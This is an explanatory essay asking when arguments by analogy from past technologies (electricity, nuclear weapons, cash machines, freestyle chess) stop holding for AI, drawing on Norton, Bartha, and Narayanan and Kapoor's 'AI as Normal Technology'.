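# Whether analogies between AI and past technologies expire as AI becomes more capable and autonomous

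## What makes an analogy between a past technology and AI sound?

People often reason about artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with a technology they already understand, such as electricity or the internet. Forecasters, firms and legislators rely on these comparisons because nobody has data on the future of AI, while the history of electricity is on record. A typical argument is that AI will take decades to change how firms work, because electricity took decades to change how factories worked and AI, like electricity, is useful to almost every industry. Such an argument may be good when someone first makes it but bad some years later if AI has changed. Whether the argument still holds depends on what made it good, and philosophers of science still disagree about that.

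An argument by analogy compares a familiar case, called the source, with the case under discussion, called the target. Here the source is a past technology and the target is AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the simplest form of the argument. The premises are that the source and target are alike in certain known respects and that the source has some further feature. The conclusion is that the target has that feature too, or a similar one.

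### Why likeness licenses too much

Bad arguments can take this form as well as good ones. Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, calls it "bare analogy" and collects cases where it misled people. The moon has large depressions that look like the basins of Earth's seas, but they hold no water. Sound waves travel through air and water waves through water, so nineteenth-century physicists, who had good evidence that light is a wave, supposed that light must also travel through something, which they called the ether. Physicists abandoned the idea not long after Einstein introduced his theory of relativity. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid would, which suggested that the total amount of heat never changes. But by the mid-nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat and work convert into each other.

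Logic textbooks warn against weak analogies, but Norton points out that this warning wouldn't have helped even a careful physicist in 1820, because the analogy between light and sound looked strong until people learned more about light. One textbook author, George Joyce, tried in 1936 to make arguments from analogy more reliable by requiring a causal connection between the similarity and the inferred feature. That requirement doesn't rule out inferring an ether that carries light, since a wave and its medium are closely connected.

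Counting similarities doesn't show whether an analogy is sound, because a similarity can count against the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example: microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple organisms might live, or might once have lived, on Mars. Some 3.5 billion years ago Mars was probably warmer than it is now, and so less like Antarctica. Yet it was more likely to support life then, because cold hinders life. Counting matching features would wrongly favor the colder Mars of today. Likewise, adding another resemblance to a long list of ways AI is like electricity doesn't strengthen the analogy unless that resemblance bears on the conclusion.

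### Norton's answer: a fact that covers both cases

Norton's alternative, set out in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), starts by comparing two inductive inferences with the same form. The first is that some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do. Chemists confidently rely on the first, but the second is fragile. The difference comes from a fact about chemistry. Samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a loose name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Even the first inference depends on a generalization about elements that has exceptions. Sulphur, for example, has several solid forms that melt at different temperatures.

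Norton concludes from such cases that no universal rule can sort good inductive inferences from bad ones. Any attempt at one is either too vague to exclude the wax or has to mention particular facts about elements and mixtures, which makes it no longer universal. The warrant for an inference is what justifies the step from premises to conclusion, and Norton thinks it is always a fact about the subject matter, which is true in some domain and may be false outside it.

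The warrant for an analogy is a fact that is true of both its source and its target. Norton calls this the "fact of analogy". His first worked example is Galileo's argument that the moon has mountains. Through his telescope, Galileo saw bright points in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and then merged with the lit part, just as peaks on Earth catch the morning sun before the plains do. The shared fact is that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows on both bodies. This let Galileo use geometry to calculate the mountains' heights from how far ahead of the edge their peaks lit up. He got heights of up to four miles, which compares well with modern figures.

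Galileo's analogy hardly depends on Earth itself. Norton remarks that Galileo could just as well have used a person's head turning beside a lantern, since the tip of the nose lights up before the rest of the face. The comparison with Earth is a convenient way to describe how light falls on any uneven body. The inference that the moon has seas fails by the same standard, because no fact true of both Earth and the moon makes a low basin hold water.

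Galileo's only risk was that the shared fact might not hold. He suspected that some dense substance covered the moon and bent the light, so he had to assume that this substance was not producing the bright points as a sort of mirage. A sceptic would have had to investigate the substance, because finding more resemblances between the moon and Earth would not have tested that assumption.

Physicists settle doubts about an analogy by testing what it implies. In the 1930s they began to treat the atomic nucleus as if it were a drop of liquid. John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf, in a standard treatise on nuclear physics, listed the similarities and differences and suspected that the likeness was superficial. They then calculated what the drop model implied and compared the results with measurements. The model did badly on the energy levels of nuclei but well on fission. It implies that a nucleus becomes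 unstable when the square of its number of protons, divided by its total number of protons and neutrons, reaches about 42. For uranium-238 the figure is about 35.6, close enough to the limit that the nucleus should be prone to fission, and physicists have traditionally counted that as a success for the model. The drop analogy is therefore sound for one conclusion and unsound for another. Similarly, the question of whether AI is "like electricity" has no answer until someone names the conclusion they want to draw.

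### The Reynolds analogy: a shared fact with limits

The Reynolds analogy rests on a shared fact that engineers can test to the second decimal place, and they know its limits well. It is named after Osborne Reynolds, who studied steam boilers in the 1870s, though Norton doubts that Reynolds meant quite what modern textbooks attribute to him. When a hot fluid runs through a cooler pipe, it loses both momentum and heat to the wall. The shared fact is that in turbulent flow the same eddies carry both, as they sweep fluid between the middle of the pipe and the wall.

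The analogy is the equation f/8 = St. Engineers get the friction factor, f, from the pressure drop along the pipe. The Stanton number, St, is the rate at which heat reaches the wall as a fraction of the most the flow could deliver. Heat transfer is harder to measure than pressure, so the equation saves a great deal of work. With a friction factor of 0.02, the Stanton number should be 0.02/8 = 0.0025.

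This is roughly right for air but badly wrong for water. Lienhard and Lienhard (2024), in *A Heat Transfer Textbook*, trace the error to a very thin layer of fluid next to the wall. Eddies die out there, so momentum and heat have to cross by molecular motion, which carries them at different rates. The Prandtl number (Pr) is the rate at which momentum spreads through a fluid divided by the rate at which heat does. It is near 1 for gases but about 7 for water at room temperature, so in water heat crosses the layer more slowly than momentum.

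The standard correction, which the chemical engineer Allan Colburn published in 1933, multiplies f/8 by Pr^(−2/3). For room-temperature water that gives 0.0025 × 7^(−2/3), or about 0.0007. The uncorrected analogy is too high by a factor of nearly four. Colburn's formula is itself only a fair approximation, and Lienhard and Lienhard prefer a newer one that represents the wall layer explicitly:

St = (f/8) / [1 + 12.7 (Pr^(2/3) − 1) √(f/8)]

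This gives about 0.0009 for the same water, so the error is a factor of 2.7 by the better formula. The table shows both corrections for three cases, all in a smooth pipe with a friction factor of 0.02.

| Fluid | Prandtl number | Reynolds analogy | Colburn's correction | Newer formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 0.71 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0029 |
| Water at 50 °C | 3.61 | 0.0025 | 0.0011 | 0.0013 |
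| Water at room temperature | 7 | 0.0025 | 0.0007 | 0.0009 |

The column for the Reynolds analogy never changes, because f/8 = St has no term for the type of fluid in the pipe. An engineer who had checked the analogy only on air would have no warning of a problem when switching to water, and would expect the pipe to shed heat about three times as fast as it does. Warming the water shrinks the error, even though the equation stays the same. According to the engineering encyclopedia Thermopedia, the analogy holds exactly for heat and momentum when the flow along a surface is smooth and eddy-free, there is no pressure gradient, and the Prandtl number is 1. No ordinary pipe meets these conditions, because it takes a pressure difference to push fluid through it.

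Even the corrected version has limits that experts missed. In smooth flow over a flat plate, Colburn's relation holds if the plate's temperature is uniform. If the plate gives off heat evenly instead, heat transfer is about 38 per cent higher and the relation fails. Colburn plotted data from an experiment of the second kind, and for over a decade they seemed to agree with his formula. In 1946 he admitted to his colleague Max Jakob that he had made a slide-rule error in the plot, and that the corrected data lay above the line. According to Lienhard and Lienhard, neither man noticed that the difference came from how the plate was heated.

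### Hesse, Bartha and the place of the shared fact

Other philosophers have tried to keep some general guidance. Mary Hesse, in a 1966 book on models and analogies in science, arranged an analogy as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the columns. Vertical relations are the causal links within a column, such as the link between the need to rebuild factories for electricity and electricity's slow spread. Hesse required some observable similarity between the two cases, a causal link in the source between the known likeness and the feature to be inferred, and no evidence that the target lacks anything essential to that link. The fluid theory of heat failed this last test once physicists learned that heat is not conserved. Gentner (2025), a psychologist who studies analogy, considers Hesse's analysis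 a substantial advance, though later accounts represent the relations in finer detail. The first requirement is hard to defend, because mathematicians reason by analogy about unobservable things. Norton also finds it too restrictive, since it would count against the fruitful analogy between gravity and electrostatic force, which rests on a shared mathematical law. He objects to the second requirement too, because philosophers have never agreed on what a causal relation is.

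Paul Bartha's 2010 articulation model drops the requirement of observable similarity and relies almost entirely on the vertical relations, which may be causal, statistical, explanatory or mathematical. The first step is to spell out how the known features of the source lead to the further one. Suppose someone knows that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and guesses that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given total edge length. The proof for rectangles uses a formula for area, a formula for perimeter, a fixed total and a theorem about finding the maximum of a function. The second step is to look for counterparts of these critical features in the target. At least one must be known to hold there, and none may be known to fail. Boxes meet both conditions, but this shows only that the guess about cubes is plausible enough to investigate.

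Bartha's main objection in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020) is that the theory gets the order of events wrong for many respectable arguments. Bartha accepts the theory for Galileo's mountains and the Reynolds analogy, where people had independent grounds for the shared fact before they used it. But people often have no such grounds. For example, the three medians of a triangle meet at a point, so one conjectures that the four medians of a tetrahedron do too. The general theorem that covers both shapes comes later, if at all, and the conjecture is part of why mathematicians look for it. Archaeologists who interpret ancient European cave art through the practices of the San people of southern Africa also have no agreed generalisation about human beings to rely on. Bartha argues that in such cases the shared fact is the end point of the reasoning, so it cannot be the basis for that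 reasoning. A theory that requires people to find the shared fact first does not help them when they most need it.

In his reply, *Author's responses* (Norton 2020), Norton agrees with "almost everything" Bartha says, including the point that scientists may discover the shared fact only at the end. But he says his account explains what makes an analogy good, not how scientists find good ones. On his account, a good analogy rests on a shared fact that is true, whether or not the reasoner can state it, and without such a fact the inference is a fallacy. He discusses one of Bartha's examples, the nineteenth-century idea that the bright lines in hydrogen's spectrum come from vibrations like those of a violin string or a tuning fork. Bartha had objected that this inference had no warrant on Norton's account. Norton agrees and thinks that is the right verdict, since the lines turned out to come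 from quantum jumps.

Bartha's model and Norton's standard partly answer different questions. Bartha's model explains why it was sensible for a physicist in 1871 to follow the violin analogy and look for whole-number ratios among the frequencies, even though a physicist who had bet money on finding them would have lost it. Most comparisons between AI and past technologies are closer to the bet. A government that puts off retraining programmes because electricity spread slowly is acting on the analogy, which goes well beyond treating it as a source of hypotheses to investigate. Norton's standard seems right for that use, and it is demanding because the shared fact has to be true of AI.

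The shared fact also has to be known, or at least reasonably believed, and here Norton's position is less clear than his reply suggests. Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, finds two theories in the 2003 paper. In some passages the fact itself licenses the inference, whether or not anyone knows it; in others the reasoner must already know the fact. The philosopher Thomas Kelly had objected in 2010 that the first version would make people's inferences rational merely because they happened to live in a world whose facts supported them. Skeels argues that neither version solves the problem of justifying induction, which was Norton's larger ambition. For judging analogies with AI, that problem matters less than the difference between the two versions. On the first, an argument can stop being good without anyone noticing, while the second requires anyone who uses the argument to have some evidence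 that the shared fact still holds.

Norton and Bartha do agree that a difference between source and target blocks the inference if it removes something the conclusion depends on. Other differences, however striking, do not weaken it. Bartha's test is that no critical feature may be known to be absent from the target. For Norton, a fact shared by source and target warrants the inference, so if the target lacks the property that justified the conclusion, the inference has no warrant.

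British courts have reasoned in the same way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The manufacturer owed her reasonable care, partly because she had no chance to examine the drink first. By analogy, a later court extended the duty to an engineering firm whose negligent repair had caused a lift to collapse, although a lift has little in common with a bottle of ginger beer. Another court refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. Many arguments that treat AI as one more tool similarly depend on somebody checking the system's output before anyone relies on it, and they fail where nobody does.

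## Which shared facts do comparisons with AI depend on?

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, works out the comparison between AI and past technologies more fully than most. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They argue against picturing AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They assume that AI, despite obvious differences, is similar enough to past technologies for the usual patterns of adoption to apply, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. Similarity alone doesn't justify that assumption, as the ether and the lunar seas showed, so their argument depends on the particular facts that support it.

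### Why the effects should take decades

The essay distinguishes four stages that people often treat as one. Invention is developing new AI methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation is developing products that use those methods. Adoption is a person or firm deciding to use a product, and diffusion is the technology's spread into regular productive use, which may come long after its release. In an example from a review in the online law journal Jotwell, building the next language model is invention, building a better legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to take up the tool in large numbers is diffusion.

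Different things slow each stage. Narayanan listed several in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 World Bank talk with the same title as the essay. Researchers herd around the same ideas, which slows invention. Product developers have to close the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably. A model may pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different. Users need time to learn, and organisations may have to restructure themselves, as factories did when they electrified, or wait for laws and norms to change. Slow adoption also holds back innovation, because developers improve a product by learning from its use. Narayanan's example is self-driving cars, which took decades.

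The talk included an estimate of how far use lagged behind access. About 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. Narayanan put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that people got about a quarter more done in the hours when they used AI. That gain is large for the individual worker but hard to see in national statistics.

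Better AI may not help much even where people do use it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the parts of a workflow that AI speeds up are rarely the bottlenecks, because earlier technologies have already sped up whatever was easy. Suppose a legal case takes 100 days and drafting accounts for ten of them. A system that drafts instantly would shorten the case to 90 days, but better drafting could not shorten it further, because the remaining time goes to courts, clients and regulators. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks.

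"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that AI's transformative effects will take decades even if AI improves quickly. According to the guide to the paper, neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to this view. Many of the limits on how fast the effects arrive lie outside the AI system, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. News about what AI can do is therefore weak evidence against the argument, unless it bears on one of those outside limits.

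### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription for how people should treat it. Each of these claims needs its own support.

Present-day data can support the description of AI as a normal general-purpose technology. The journalist Derek Thompson concluded that the economy so far looked as one would expect under that description, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). He pointed to average GDP growth, unemployment below five per cent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

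Those figures are weak evidence for or against the prediction, because an economy that AI will change gradually over 40 years could look much the same today as one that it will change abruptly in five. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a related objection. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor jump from the claim that effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies, when the effects may be gradual only at first. That is a good reply to anyone who relies on the employment figures, but it is less fair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who base their prediction on the causes of delay. Their prediction still depends on those causes persisting, and their working assumption leaves it to other people to produce evidence that the causes won't persist. That seems a reasonable place to start, but it is no reason to stop checking whether the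 causes still hold.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. This prescription is partly a matter of values. People would have even more reason to want control if AI became harder to control, so the claim that they should keep it doesn't depend on the paper's prediction about AI. The claims that they can keep it, and that ordinary policy is enough, would be wrong if the prediction were wrong. The prediction also depends to some extent on the prescription, because the paper says human choices could still bring about a very different future.

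### Three facts and the conclusions they support

Much of the argument depends on three facts that AI is supposed to share with earlier technologies. A factory motor drives whatever machine someone connects to it, a weaver can see whether the cloth is flawed, and firms took decades to reorganise around electric power. The table pairs each fact with the conclusion it supports and sorts other conclusions by whether they depend on that fact.

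| Shared fact | Conclusion it supports | What falls if the fact fails | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| People direct AI as a tool | Its effects are those of its users | Tracing every harm to someone's choice; preventing harm by governing users alone | The forecast of slow economic change, if firms are slow to adopt autonomous systems too |
| People check its output | They catch errors before the errors do harm | Relying on a system that often makes mistakes | The responsibility of users, including those who chose not to check |
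| Organisations adopt it slowly | There is time to adapt | The forecast of decades; putting off help for displaced workers | Human control of AI, where people still direct and check it |

Human direction of AI can weaken by degrees. An AI agent uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps without instruction at each one. Somebody still sets the task, and Narayanan expects most work in the future to consist of specifying tasks and controlling AI. A person who gives an agent a job is in roughly the position of an employer, who may be responsible for what an employee does without having chosen each action. Someone therefore remains responsible, but the agent's effects may not be the ones its user intended, because it may do harm through a step that nobody chose. Laws and safeguards aimed at malicious users would miss such a case. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote with three colleagues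 in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, of "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help.

The fact about checking holds in medicine. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors reported using AI. Many uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes, and about 12 per cent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Even an unreliable system can help with a second opinion, since it may notice something the doctor missed and the doctor still decides. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from handing over the decision.

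A made-up example shows how much the checking contributes. If a system gets 2 per cent of cases wrong and reviewers catch nine errors in ten, one case in 500 ends badly. If the reviewers stop looking, one case in 50 does, although the system is no worse than before. A system ten times as accurate would bring the rate back to one in 500 without review. Few cases would then end badly again, but the reason would be the new system's accuracy. The comparison with past technologies would no longer support the conclusion, and someone would have to measure that accuracy directly.

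Review is effective only if the person checking has the time, skill and authority to find and stop an error. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect people to approve every action an AI system takes. They think such a rule would remove most of the benefit of automation, so reviewers would either approve actions without checking them or lose out to less careful competitors. They rely instead on other kinds of oversight, and predict that developers will invent more of them as AI advances. Their safety argument can therefore still hold after case-by-case checking ends, provided the newer methods work, but the simpler argument that AI is safe because somebody always looks at its output cannot.

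Slow adoption of AI supports fewer conclusions than people often think. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say that their argument about jobs depends on how fast AI spreads, while their argument about misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. An attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing damage, so even if firms take 30 years to adopt AI, it doesn't follow that society has 30 years to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks. Slow adoption may even make such attacks harder to defend against, because Kapoor and Narayanan's examples of poorly defended institutions include schools, hospitals and small government agencies, which would have to take up new defensive tools quickly. Thompson accepts their view of the labour market but rejects their view of the risks, and they agree that this is coherent because the two arguments depend on different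 facts.

The three facts affect one another, however. Safety concerns help to slow adoption, so a firm that stops checking can also adopt AI faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes another link, which people who expect rapid diffusion emphasise. Highly capable systems might adapt themselves to an organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their own deployment. AI that needed less direction would then also spread faster, and advances in capability could overturn the forecast that adoption will take decades. The last column of the table is reliable only where one fact can stop being true while the others still hold.

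### The nuclear comparison rests on other facts

Another popular comparison, with nuclear weapons, hardly depends on these three facts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which propose controlling AI through its physical inputs. Governments can limit who builds nuclear bombs by guarding the enriched uranium or similar material that bombs need, which is hard to obtain. They might similarly limit who trains the most advanced AI by controlling the specialised chips that training requires in large numbers. Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace" proposal, modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", would have member countries regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits and restrict supplies to countries that stay out.

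The comparison with uranium depends on AI needing a scarce physical input. If AI agents ran whole companies with nobody directing or checking them, the comparison with electricity would be useless for most purposes, but controlling chips might work as well as before. The comparison with uranium would expire at once if somebody found a way to train advanced models on ordinary computers, even if firms went on adopting AI as slowly as they adopted electric motors.

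Kapoor and Narayanan think the nuclear comparison already fails because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. The core techniques are public, and they estimate that rival states can match the most advanced systems within months. Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that fission takes rare materials and complex infrastructure, while a model spreads easily once its developer releases the weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. The comparison has some force for training a leading model from scratch, because chips are a real constraint there. It gives much less reason to think governments can keep a capability out of other people's hands, because anyone can download released weights.

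Other critics object that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, calls the analogy conceptually flawed for this reason. This difference doesn't make chips any less scarce, but it makes restricting them more harmful, because hospitals, banks and universities use the same chips.

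Narayanan and Kapoor also use a nuclear comparison when they discuss accidents, but with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but not power stations. When a power station had an accident, people nearby bore the harm, and in many countries the public turned against the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar check on careless uses of AI. Their comparison depends on harm falling mainly on the society that was careless, which would not be true of an AI accident that spread across borders through shared software.

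Hatz also found that many writers use nuclear history in ways that don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. Some borrow its vocabulary for describing how rival states deter each other. Others study failures such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, in one of the works Hatz reviewed, conclude from this that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Their warning depends on how rival governments treat each other, so it would still apply if chips became abundant.

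## What does it mean for an analogy to expire, and has it happened before?

An analogy expires when the thing it describes changes and loses a feature the analogy depends on. The comparison with uranium, for example, would expire if AI developers no longer needed scarce chips. The analogy between light and sound waves, which led physicists to believe in the ether, did not expire, because light had not changed and the analogy had never been a good one.

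When an analogy expires, it is no longer a reason to believe its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true for some other reason. A forecaster whose analogy has expired needs new evidence and can't assume the opposite.

### Four ways an analogy can fail

Sometimes an analogy fails because the two things never shared the supposed fact. *The Material Theory of Induction* mentions the lines on Mars that looked like canals, and whales, which resemble fish but don't have gills or lay eggs. Better information would have prevented these mistakes at any time.

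An analogy lapses when a fact shared by the source and the target stops being true of the target. Checking at the outset doesn't prevent this, because the fact was still true then, so someone has to check again later.

People can also draw conclusions about systems other than the ones they studied. Suppose a hospital finds that its doctors check every suggestion from a program that drafts notes, and concludes that they will also check its successor, which orders tests by itself. The finding about the old program is still true, but it is little evidence about the new one. Whether this counts as a lapse depends on how we define the target. If the target is one unchanging program, nothing has lapsed, but if it is "AI in this hospital", a fact that was true of it last year may be false now.

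Finally, the shared fact may still hold while a new feature of the target blocks the inference. The philosopher John Pollock called information that blocks an inference in this way an undercutting defeater. His standard example is an object that looks red. Someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on it loses their reason to think it is red, although it may still be red. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false, such as a reliable friend's report that the object looked white in daylight.

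An analogy with AI could fail in the same way. A firm might have a person review every order that a trading program proposes, until a new version sends each order to the exchange before the review. The person would still check every order, but the checks would no longer prevent losses. The fact that mattered was "a person checks every order before it goes out", and that fact would have lapsed. Most undercutting defeaters become lapses once someone states the shared fact in full. But people usually state it briefly, and a manager who monitored only whether reviews took place would see no change.

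| Failure | The shared fact | Example | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never held | False from the start | Canals on Mars | Studying the target before using the analogy |
| Lapse | True, then false | Branch visits after mobile banking | Measuring the fact again at intervals |
| Different systems | Still true of the systems people studied | Doctors' checks on an older program | Naming the systems the conclusion covers |
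| Undercutting defeater | Still true | Reviews that come after the order has gone out | Looking for new features that affect the conclusion |

### The persistence premise

A forecast needs the shared fact to be true in the future as well as now. Suppose someone argues in 2026 that AI will change office work only slowly over the next 20 years. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

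1. Electricity changed factory work slowly because firms adopted it slowly.
2. Firms are adopting AI slowly now.
3. Firms will go on adopting AI slowly until 2046.

The third is the persistence premise, which says that the shared fact will stay true throughout the forecast period (the time the conclusion covers). People usually leave it out. Evidence about present adoption, however good, supports the second premise but does not settle the third. If we had reason to expect slow adoption only until 2032, the conclusion would also hold only until 2032.

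Norton's objection to universal rules of induction also applies to the rule that whatever has been true for a long time will probably stay true, which one might use to justify the persistence premise. The rule supports good forecasts, such as that sunlight will go on casting straight shadows on the moon, but it also supports bad ones. In 2010, a bank analyst using it would have concluded that teller jobs were safe, because they had held up for more than two decades while cash machines spread.

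The two forecasts differ in why each fact had lasted. Light travels in straight lines because of physical laws that don't change. A legal requirement that a doctor sign each prescription is less permanent, but it lasts until legislators repeal it, which usually takes time and happens in public. The premise has much weaker support where the shared fact depends on a limitation that companies are working to remove. People check AI's output partly because it contains errors, and developers make more money if it contains fewer. So a long record of checking is poor evidence that the checking will continue.

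Social scientists have a similar problem with their findings. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, uses the term temporal validity for whether a finding from one time applies at a later one. Researchers often combine experiments from several places to predict what a policy would do in a new place. One method requires that every relevant condition in the new place also occur somewhere in the places already studied. When a condition is missing, researchers can in principle study more places, but they cannot study the future. New conditions keep appearing, so past conditions are only a subset of those that will exist later.

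Munger's example is censorship. Governments that controlled the press used to get favourable coverage, and studies from before the mid-2000s would have found this. The relationship broke down once enough people had phones with cameras and internet access. The earlier studies could not have measured the effect of smartphones, because nobody had one. Munger concludes that some appeal to similarity is unavoidable, because an analyst has to judge which of the old conditions the new one most resembles. On his account, even social scientists with good experiments argue by analogy when they predict.

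*Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, a reply to a later version of the argument, suggests that Munger may be too pessimistic about research in practice. A study that Munger describes gives the reply some support. It used census data from 166 combinations of country and year to examine how the sexes of a family's first two children affect whether the parents have more. Models built on more than 50 of those combinations could generally predict the effect in the others without bias. But a strictly enforced two-child policy would reduce the effect to zero, and no one could have predicted that from the data.

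Munger thinks some kinds of knowledge decay faster than others. He worries most about research on online behaviour, where the subject changes faster than academics can publish. AI seems closer to that case than to family size, so the fact that a pattern in AI has held for a few years isn't enough to support the premise that it will persist.

### Would a well-stated argument ever expire?

One could object that nothing expires. If it was true in 1995 that cash machines don't reduce the number of tellers as long as customers still have to visit a branch for other services, it is true now. On this view, a sound argument would have included its time limit from the start, and anyone who left it out argued badly.

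The objection is right that a conditional statement doesn't become false when its condition stops being met. But people mostly repeat conclusions without the conditions, because a short lesson is easier to remember and to use against an opponent. For example, "Cash machines didn't replace tellers" works better in a speech without the clause about branch visits. When someone uses the short version as a reason to act, that version has to be sound.

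The objection also requires more foresight than people have. In 1973 American judges had no reason to write an exception for a pocket-sized object holding years of someone's letters and photographs, because no such object existed. But they could have stated the fact they were relying on, that what people carry in their pockets reveals only a little about them. Stating such a fact takes no foresight, and although the argument can still expire, later readers can check whether the fact is still true.

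### Cash machines and bank tellers

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, made the teller case well known in a 2015 book. According to CCIA, a technology trade association, he found that about 400,000 cash machines came into use in the United States between the 1980s and 2010, while the number of tellers grew from around 500,000 to nearly 600,000. Tellers spent less time on cash and more on selling products and helping customers with complicated requests.

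Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each bank branch needed, but they also made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them. A hypothetical bank with 100 branches and 20 tellers in each employs 2,000 tellers. If machines cut the staff to 14 a branch and the bank expands to 150 branches, it employs 2,100. If it stays at 100 branches, it employs 1,400. The lesson that automation preserves teller jobs therefore depended on growth in branches, which in turn depended on customers having to visit them.

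Mobile banking ended that dependence, starting in about 2010. According to a commentary on AI and jobs in Fortune (2026), a cash machine automated one task, while mobile banking largely automated the whole trip to the bank. The share of customers who named the branch as their main way of banking fell from 36 per cent in 2007 to 9 per cent in 2025. The commentary adds that technology was not the only cause.

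Teller employment fell too. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the decline since 2010 at nearly 30 per cent and the decline in job advertisements at almost two-thirds. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 teller jobs in 2025. That is more than 40 per cent below the "nearly 600,000" in CCIA's account, but the Burning Glass figures imply a starting point nearer 485,000. The sources evidently count tellers differently, though both comparisons show a decline.

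The Bureau of Labor Statistics predicted the decline in bank teller jobs but underestimated its speed. In 2017 it expected these jobs to fall by around 8 per cent through 2026, but Bankrate (2019) reported that they had already fallen by slightly more than that one year after the forecast. The Bureau's outlook for 2018 to 2028 projected a further 12 per cent fall. Its current outlook projects a 13 per cent fall between 2025 and 2035, with fewer branches and fewer tellers in each.

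Bessen's figures for the years up to 2010 are still correct, but the fact that made them a guide to the next banking technology no longer holds. It had been weakening for about five years when his book appeared, and CCIA's retelling still stops the count at 2010. The August 2026 Fortune commentary is more careful: it covers both halves of the story and treats the cash machine as an early phase that a more disruptive one may follow.

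### Freestyle chess

In 2005 organisers began holding "freestyle" chess tournaments, in which players could use any computer help they liked. People called a human playing with chess programs a "centaur". In a retelling by the blogger O'Nolan, two amateurs with three ordinary computers outdid both the chess supercomputer Hydra and teams of grandmasters with their own computers. People concluded that a person working with a machine beats the machine alone.

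That claim is stronger than it sounds. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes two gains. Write P(H) for the performance of the human, P(A) for that of the machine and P(H+A) for that of the two together. The human gains from the machine's help if P(H+A) is greater than P(H), which has long been easy to achieve. The combination is worth having for its own sake only if

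P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)} > 0

so that the pair beats whichever of the two is stronger alone. Once engines were much better than people, this came down to whether the human still added anything to the engine.

Between 2005 and 2008, humans improved on chess engines' play in freestyle events, where players could consult engines, though by less than is often claimed. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, compared 850 performances from the eight main freestyle events with about as many by engines alone, using a later and stronger engine to check the moves. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched that engine's choices, but their average error was slightly larger.

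The human contribution disappeared earlier in fast games than in slow ones. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), by the economist Tyler Cowen, reported that people had for some time added nothing in games lasting 30 or 60 seconds. At 90 minutes a game, the best teams had beaten engines in about 2008, but by 2013 some players doubted they still could. With a day for each move, most thought people still helped.

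A tournament the next year tested the middle case. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports the results after 18 of the tournament's 29 rounds, played at 90 minutes a game plus 15 seconds a move. Centaurs had won 24 games against engines playing alone, drawn 59 and lost 13, a score of 53.5 to 42.5. On the Elo scale, which rates chess players, their 55.7 per cent score corresponds to a gap of only about 40 points. With so many draws, two equally strong sides would produce a margin at least that large by luck about one time in 15. The centaurs also had the white pieces, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games, including 20 of their 24 wins. One privately developed engine, running on powerful hardware, scored 15 points out of 30 against them.

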